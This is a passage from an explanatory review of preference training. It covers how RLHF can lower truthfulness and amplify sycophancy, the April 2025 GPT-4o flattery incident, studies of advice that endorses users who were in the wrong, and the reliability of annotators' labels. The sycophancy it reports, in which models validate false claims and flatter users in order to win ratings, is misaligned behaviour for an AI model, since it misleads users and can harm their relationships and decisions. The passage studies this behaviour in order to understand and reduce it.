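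Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite on the same test. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels Bai and colleagues had collected. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, apparently relative to its starting level. But the models got better at recognising immoral actions, missing about 39% of them instead of 57%.

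Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju first trained each model to imitate the answers that annotators had chosen, and most of the fall in truthfulness happened in this step, before any reinforcement learning or DPO. Their result is therefore weak evidence that strong optimisation made the models less truthful. The cause may instead be that the chosen answers contained many falsehoods, which is plausible because Bai and colleagues hadn't expected annotators to do much fact-checking.

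The two teams also measured different things. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju had models pick from four or five answers, while the InstructGPT result comes from answers the models wrote. The shop experiment suggests that the two measures can give different results, since training changed what the model told customers far more than it changed its multiple-choice answers. InstructGPT also came in a much larger size, so it could probably produce more answers that were both true and appealing, as in the easier of the two worked examples.

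The information available to annotators may matter even more. When InstructGPT summarised a text, the text was part of the prompt, so an annotator could notice an invented detail and prefer the other answer. In the simulated shop, the customer couldn't see the product record, and a false claim earned the same rating as a true one. If this explains much of the difference, developers could use preference training to produce more truthful models by showing annotators the relevant sources and giving them time to read them, or by asking for ratings only after the customer has seen the product.

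## Does preference training teach models to agree with the user?

Preference training can teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the model should correct or qualify what they said. It happens on some questions but not others, and annotators don't seem to prefer flattery in general.

### The case against human feedback

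Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chat models they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models praised an argument more if the user said she liked it and less if she said she disliked it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The models could name the author of a famous poem when asked directly, but when a user credited the poem to someone else, the models often repeated the error.

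All five models had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers checked whether annotators had encouraged this behaviour. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness labels and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the annotators' choices from these features. Other things equal, annotators were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

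In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they picked the most convincing of 4,096 drafts of a sycophantic answer. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up mostly preferred an answer that corrected the user and explained why, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 gave similar results. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher on 95% of all the misconceptions.

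Optimisation had mixed effects. Best-of-N with this reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training had probably contributed too.

### When agreement is the right answer

When a user correctly says that antibiotics won't help her cold, a good answer agrees with her. If most of what users say is true, annotators who care only about truth will pick answers that agree with the user more often than answers that correct her. A preference for agreement is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy unless the researcher also knows whether the user was right.

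Sharma and colleagues partly dealt with this by including truthfulness among their features. But GPT-4 decided which answers were truthful, and if it missed a falsehood, their analysis could not have distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement.

Agreement can also be right when there is no fact to check. Someone who says she feels lonely after moving to a new city usually needs no correction. But if she adds that her old friends must have secretly hated her, a model that agrees endorses a claim she has given no evidence for.

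### How training amplifies a tilt

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. They considered prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with her and those that don't. Under the exponential formula from the first section, the share of answers that agree after training is

new share = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

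where p is the share that agreed before training, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. So training raises agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, or in other words when agreeing answers carry more exponential weight on average.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between one answer that agrees with the user's false claim and one that doesn't. If annotators pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With that preference held fixed, a policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time will agree about 53% of the time after training at β = 2 and 75% at β = 4.

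The result also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise this to about 7% at β = 4. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

Real answers vary in quality, and a few outstanding ones can determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is unusually persuasive and scores 3. The agreeing answers average 0.3, so light training slightly reduces agreement. But at β = 2, the persuasive answer is weighted so heavily that agreement rises from 30% to 87%. A developer who compared average rewards, or tested the model after light training, would have expected agreement to fall. Stronger training can also reduce agreement when average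 rewards favor it, if a few corrections are so good that annotators almost always choose them.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

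The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers that a model had written without instructions to agree or disagree. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. This may explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others.

### Who wrote the prompt?

Annotators might favour agreement because they want to take the user's side, like Ben in the antibiotics example, or because they share the user's mistaken belief, like Ann.

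Shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because anyone who asks a question based on a misconception is likely to hold it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators. If they are right, the misconception experiment made human feedback look more reliable than it is, because the crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's mistake.

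Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the simple example, λ is 0.49, which exactly cancels the reward gap, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the model already had.

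The proposal requires a way to recognise both false claims and agreement with them during training. A developer who couldn't tell which claims were false would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is hard to detect too, because an answer can endorse a claim by leaving out the facts against it, and under strong optimisation a model may learn whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty with best-of-N sampling, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tried theirs in a full training run. They looked for the smallest penalty in order to preserve the other benefits of preference training, but haven't measured whether it would.

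### What labels reward when the user is wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how often annotators favour agreement when the user is wrong. They had a language model grade each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and classify the user's claim as valid, false, contested or impossible to verify. On 299 examples, the model's labels for whether an answer was sycophantic matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

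They applied this grader to three sets of preference labels: the set Bai and colleagues had collected, one from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has labels from annotators in five countries and was designed to study how values differ.

| Labels | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
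| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Annotators tended to prefer the more agreeable answer in all three, but the two answers being compared were most often equally agreeable. The gaps also depended on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | Bai and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
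| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bai and colleagues' annotators favoured agreement far more when the user was right than when she was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is roughly what we'd expect from people who care whether agreement is warranted. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back on such mistaken claims. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred answers that agreed with these claims, and their preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was least appropriate.

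Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so this last result fits the conjecture about prompt writers. The result doesn't test the conjecture, though, because the three datasets also differ in their instructions, their annotators and the models that wrote the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open website may pick whichever answer they like, while participants in a study of values may think harder about what a model ought to say.

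### Do the two findings conflict?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that training amplifies. Most of the evidence is compatible, even though the two views sound like opposites.

The mathematical argument requires only that annotators be biased towards agreement on some prompts where the user is wrong, not that they like agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such a bias in the Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

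A small preference for agreement in the labels can also become a large one in the trained model. Among the Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. If the answers differed only in whether they agreed with the user, this would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.36. At β = 4, a policy that originally agreed 30% of the time would then agree about 64% of the time. With Community Alignment's labels, where the more agreeable answer won about 52% of such pairs, the figure would be 39%. These calculations use an average over all claims to estimate the effect on false ones. They also assume that people chose the more agreeable answers because of the agreement itself, when those answers may simply have been better.

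Even if annotators prefer agreeing answers only when the user is right, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour agreement with false claims too. If nearly all the users' claims in the dataset are true, the model could predict most of the annotators' choices by learning that agreement is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend that developers check how labels are distributed across valid and invalid claims before training on them.

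They didn't train any models on the three sets of labels, so it is unclear how much sycophancy each set would produce. Training the same model on each set, then on versions of the sets with more false claims, would help answer this. It would also show whether reward models learn when agreement is warranted or just learn to agree.

### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than preference labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a language model that graded answers with a rubric. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually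 wrong".

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a rubric that rewarded the opposite of each value. They tested the models on SycoDrift, their set of 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95, and was still growing at the end.

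The effect is modest. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so emphasising the researchers' chosen values added about two points. They had chosen values that they expected to raise sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised it and others lowered it. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can reward sycophancy even if no annotator prefers it, by asking for support or harmony and letting a language model define those terms.

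Giving a deployed model information about the user had a larger effect. The team tested 14 models on SycoDrift with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. The increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

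The models weren't retrained between these tests, so preference training can't explain the difference between a model's answers with and without a profile. It may have made the models more responsive to profiles, but the experiment doesn't test that. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so the training methods their developers have in common don't make a high rate inevitable.

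### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

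OpenAI first admitted, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

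OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and usage were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

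Asking more users for the same kind of feedback wouldn't have helped, because the trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers, training on thumbs-up makes the model more agreeable, and this then looks like an improvement in a trial based on users' reactions. The person who presses the button has usually also written the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that case.

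OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The account also gives some evidence that reward signals can restrain sycophancy, since OpenAI says its main signal had done so. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

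### Advice that people like and act on

OpenAI noted that many more people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice. Such questions rarely have a known right answer to compare with the model's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's judgements instead. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms, but the researchers got similar results with crowdworkers' judgements.

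They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such advice affects people who receive it. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and half to a version that disapproved. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

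On a seven-point scale, users of the endorsing model also rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after endorsing advice.

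Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests endorsement mattered more than friendliness. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

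Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the effect may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Participants had reason to doubt themselves in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had judged their side to be at fault. But nobody had checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who stood their ground may have been right. Participants also rated one model at a time rather than choosing between two answers, and the researchers didn't train a model on the results. They argue that optimising for such ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

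Like the customers in the simulated shop, participants rated the advice before they could see how it turned out. A user who learned a month later that her friend was still waiting for an apology might rate the same advice much lower.

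## Do the labels record preferences that people really hold?

Some labels record preferences that annotators really hold. An annotator who picks a clear answer over a garbled one would probably pick it again next week. But annotators often have to choose even when they have no view, and their choice can then depend on the wording of the question or on what they have seen recently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out how often this happens before they look for better ways to combine labels.

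### Labels without a settled preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions. On several issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones, and he concluded that many people had no opinion but had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. According to later work that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. An annotator who has to choose between two nearly identical replies to "Hello" may likewise have no real preference. Letting annotators decline to choose, as Christiano and colleagues did when they had people compare video clips, should reduce the problem.

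People sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it, and the result depends on how they are asked. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic presented people with two gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second, so their two answers can't both have come from one fixed ranking. A common explanation is that people think more about the chance of winning when they choose, and more about the size of the prize when they name a price. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking to report, and construct an answer from whatever seems relevant at the time. Similarly, an annotator might choose a short answer over a thorough one when she sees them side by side, but give the thorough one a higher score when she rates each separately.

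Annotators can also hold firm preferences but interpret the question differently. Suppose someone tells a chat model that she has failed her driving test for the third time. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the answer that explains the most common faults. Another takes it to mean supportive and picks the answer that reassures her. A third takes it to mean practical and picks the answer that suggests booking a lesson on roundabouts. Their labels differ, but the annotators may not disagree about what she needs, because each has answered a different question. Developers who want them to answer the same question should rewrite the instructions. If the annotators understood the question the same way and still disagreed, developers might instead train models that suit different users.

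### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chat models' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs from PluriHarms.

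The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved the same answer as well as the same prompt, so in the others the annotator may have had a good reason to change her rating. The best evidence comes from 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and model, where the two ratings differed by an average of 35 points. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

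The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes and 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a rating of 47 for an answer that only repeated the user's words, and thought the last reflected a real but unsettled view. Their classification depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so it's not surprising that they classified every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from the 25 cases how common non-attitudes are.

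PluriHarms compared people's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. Most people rated both versions similarly, but 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided that they were equivalent. Some annotators may have noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant.

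Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers build checks of this kind into the collection of labels.

| Check | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same item later | The annotator has no view |
| Reword the item but keep its meaning | She constructs her preference from the wording |
| Swap the order of the two answers | She is choosing carelessly or in a hurry |
| Ask about several items that involve the same value | She has no coherent position on it |

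None of these checks would detect the problem with the driving test, because each annotator would apply her own meaning of "helpful" consistently. To find out what annotators mean, a developer would have to interview them or test whether different groups differ systematically in their responses to the same items.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she is less likely to remember her first answer. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

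### Removing the least consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the group's judgments, flipping the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and shifting mean ratings by over 13 points.

For this test, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in her ratings of random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random set.

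But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One annotator might rate every prompt about self-harm near 100, while another rates a question about preventing it low and a request for methods high. The second would look less consistent, although she may just be drawing finer distinctions. This could help explain why the less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings.

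The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by about half as much. To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took the majority view. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew panels from only the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew from only the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

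A developer's choice of annotators can clearly change the verdict, but the test doesn't show that the people removed had no real views. Most annotators' ratings varied less within themes than in random selections, so those annotators were responding to something in the content. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

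### Does inconsistency prove that there is no preference?

A person can have a stable preference and still contradict herself. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers answer A to answer B, with a reward gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks A 73% of the time. If a developer asks her twice, her two choices will differ 39% of the time. Someone with no preference would contradict herself 50% of the time. Over 20 repeated items, we'd expect about eight contradictions from the first person and ten from the second, and that difference is too small to tell them apart reliably.

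Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They object that the usual formula treats her the same as someone who is guessing or whose choice depends on the wording. The difference matters because collecting more labels would average out the guesses but not the effect of an alarming wording that every annotator sees.

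Consistent labels don't prove that an annotator has a real preference about the content either. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would pass most of these checks.

The two datasets may also make preference labels look less stable than they are, because both contain ratings on a scale, whereas RLHF usually relies on choices between answers. Someone who gives an answer 60 points one day and 80 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer that answer to the same alternative both times. The researchers who voted on SciArena, for example, repeated 94% of their earlier choices. Ghafouri and colleagues think many choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when the answers clearly differ in quality. They are more worried about unfamiliar questions and questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or gives appropriate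 emotional support.

### Labels that change with the instructions

Even when people's goals are fixed, their labels depend on how they have learned to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple delivery game. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers taught one group to prefer the route that had earned more points so far, and another to prefer the route whose decisions came closer to the best possible play. A route that collects a coin but heads away from the goal can win by the first rule and lose by the second.

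Each group's labels fitted the rule it had learned significantly better than an untrained group's labels did, although each group had only ten people. When the researchers taught people a rule in one game and tested them in another, the rule about points carried over but the rule about decisions didn't. People who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating.

Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made the labels fit the rule about points slightly but significantly better. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference in the same game.

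Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how people choose, and training annotators to choose that way can make their labels easier to interpret. In most of the experiments, this training also improved the learned rewards. The two rules differ less when annotators judge a single chat answer, because there is no sequence of moves to consider, but the difference could matter for long conversations or multi-step tasks.

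Annotators' beliefs about the system they are training can have a similar effect. Dandekar tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched neither. They then compared pairs of clips, in which one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the car drive well.

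The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no introductory video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only choices they said they were extremely confident about. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that annotators who choose differently want different things.

### Voters who became harder to please

Voters on Chatbot Arena can say that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1.26 million votes to test whether people became harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only models with fixed versions, so any change in the votes on a given pair of models should come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

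For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain this, because the share rose by 1.3 points a month even on easy prompts in English.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise either. Among voters whom the site recorded over at least a month, the share rose by 1.9 points a month. New voters also arrived with higher standards, as their first vote was about 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they joined. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

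Choices between the two answers were more stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no clear trend over the year. That share had fallen in the first months of the data, but the site collected far fewer votes then.

Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models and so judged older ones by a higher standard. This is plausible, but the quality of the models on the site rose almost in step with time, so the data can't separate the effect of quality from that of anything else that grew over the same period. The data also can't show whether voters demanded more or just noticed more flaws.

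The voters may still have had real preferences, since someone who has used a better assistant can reasonably expect more. But a developer who combines "acceptable" labels from 2023 with those from 2024 mixes two standards. The same could happen with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people also give to one answer at a time. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons to measure the drift. When they estimated the drift from other pairs and subtracted it from each model's results, the average rise fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

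### What pooling loses

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B. Perhaps 60% of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. Or perhaps 20% firmly prefer A while the other 80% have no view and choose at random, which also gives A 60% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is about 0.41 higher than B's in all three cases.

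Asking the same people again could separate these cases. If everyone has a firm preference, they will all repeat their first choice. If everyone has the same slight preference, 52% will repeat their choice. If 80% are choosing at random, 60% will, and the people who change their answers will mostly be those with no view. But developers who collect only one label from each person can't make this comparison.

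Pooling also loses how much people care. Say the 60% who prefer A would be 1 unit better off with it, while the 40% who prefer B would be 3 units better off with that. The majority chooses A. On average, though, people would be better off with B by

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units

Training can make this worse. If a policy starts out giving each answer half the time, the exponential formula raises A's share to 84% at β = 4. The people who would gain most from B then get it only 16% of the time. The calculation assumes that we can compare one person's gains with another's, which is controversial, and a label that records only a choice doesn't record how large the gains are.

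With more than two answers, the learned ranking can depend on which answers the annotators compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when labels depend on *hidden context*, standard preference learning ranks answers by a *Borda count*. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what she takes "helpful" to mean. A Borda count is a voting method that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all of them.

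Suppose there is also an answer C, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. In this example, the Borda count happens to favour the answer with the greater average benefit, because the minority ranks A below C as well as below B. That ranking doesn't measure how much they would gain. If the developer removed C from the comparisons, the reward model would favour A again.

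Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden may be affecting the labels. They applied this method to Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, and a single reward would not show this conflict. Choosing answers by the lower end of the range made models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But annotators with no view who chose at random could also produce a wide range, so a developer would still need to ask some of them the same question twice.

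## Should satisfied preferences be the goal at all?

Suppose every label recorded a stable preference and the reward model predicted each one perfectly. A developer would still need a reason to train on them. The usual reason is a short argument:

1. It is good for a person to get what she prefers.
2. Her choices reveal what she prefers.
3. So a system that aims to do her good should give her what she would choose.

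This is the simplest argument for *preferentism*, the view that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences. The view is appealing partly because developers don't need a theory of how people should live. But the argument works only if "prefers" means the same thing in both premises, and it usually doesn't. People's choices are often good evidence of what would help them, and people have some right to decide for themselves. Neither fact makes satisfying preferences a good enough goal on its own, particularly for a system that can change what people prefer.

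### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

Suppose Tom tells a chat model that he wants to learn Spanish, which is his *stated preference*. But whenever he has to write an email in Spanish, he picks a finished translation over help writing his own. Economists call a preference inferred from choices like these a *revealed preference*. Tom's *informed preference* is the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts, such as how much Spanish his next job will require, and it could match either of the other two.

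A preference label is a weak kind of revealed preference. Someone who buys a loaf of bread gives up money for it and then has to eat it, so he has a reason to choose carefully. An annotator has less reason to, because he gives up nothing by choosing an answer and seldom has to act on the one he chose.

Choices show revealed preferences more or less by definition. But it is much more plausible that people benefit from getting what they would want if they were well informed than from getting whatever they choose. A preferentist therefore has to show that revealed and informed preferences rarely differ, or find another reason to go by people's choices.

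### Mistaken beliefs

Ann, who thought that antibiotics cure colds, chose the answer that encouraged her to take them. Satisfying that preference would do her no good. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he meant her "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing.

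This makes the first premise more plausible and the second less so, because nobody can observe what Ann would choose in those conditions. A developer can show her a reliable source and ask again, but can't do so for every fact that might matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating people's mistakes as the result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. This is a sensible start, but longer thought may not correct a false belief, such as Ann's belief that antibiotics cure colds.

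"All the relevant facts" is also hard to define. A pupil who knew everything relevant to her mathematics homework wouldn't want a hint, because she would already know the answer. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed pupil might well want her actual self to have the hint. But this standard is even further from anything a developer can measure.

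Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from his account of what society should promote. A man who asks for a message to humiliate his former girlfriend may be well informed. If a system should refuse because the request is cruel, satisfying informed preferences isn't its only goal.

### Duty, resignation and regret

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you have *sympathy*, because his suffering lowers your welfare. If it makes you feel no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have *commitment*. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off, so her choice doesn't reveal what is best for her.

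Annotators do something similar whenever they follow instructions. Suppose an annotator finds a joke funny but marks it down because her employer's guidelines forbid rude jokes. Her label helps a developer who wants to know which answers follow the guidelines, but it doesn't show which answer would make her, or anyone else, better off.

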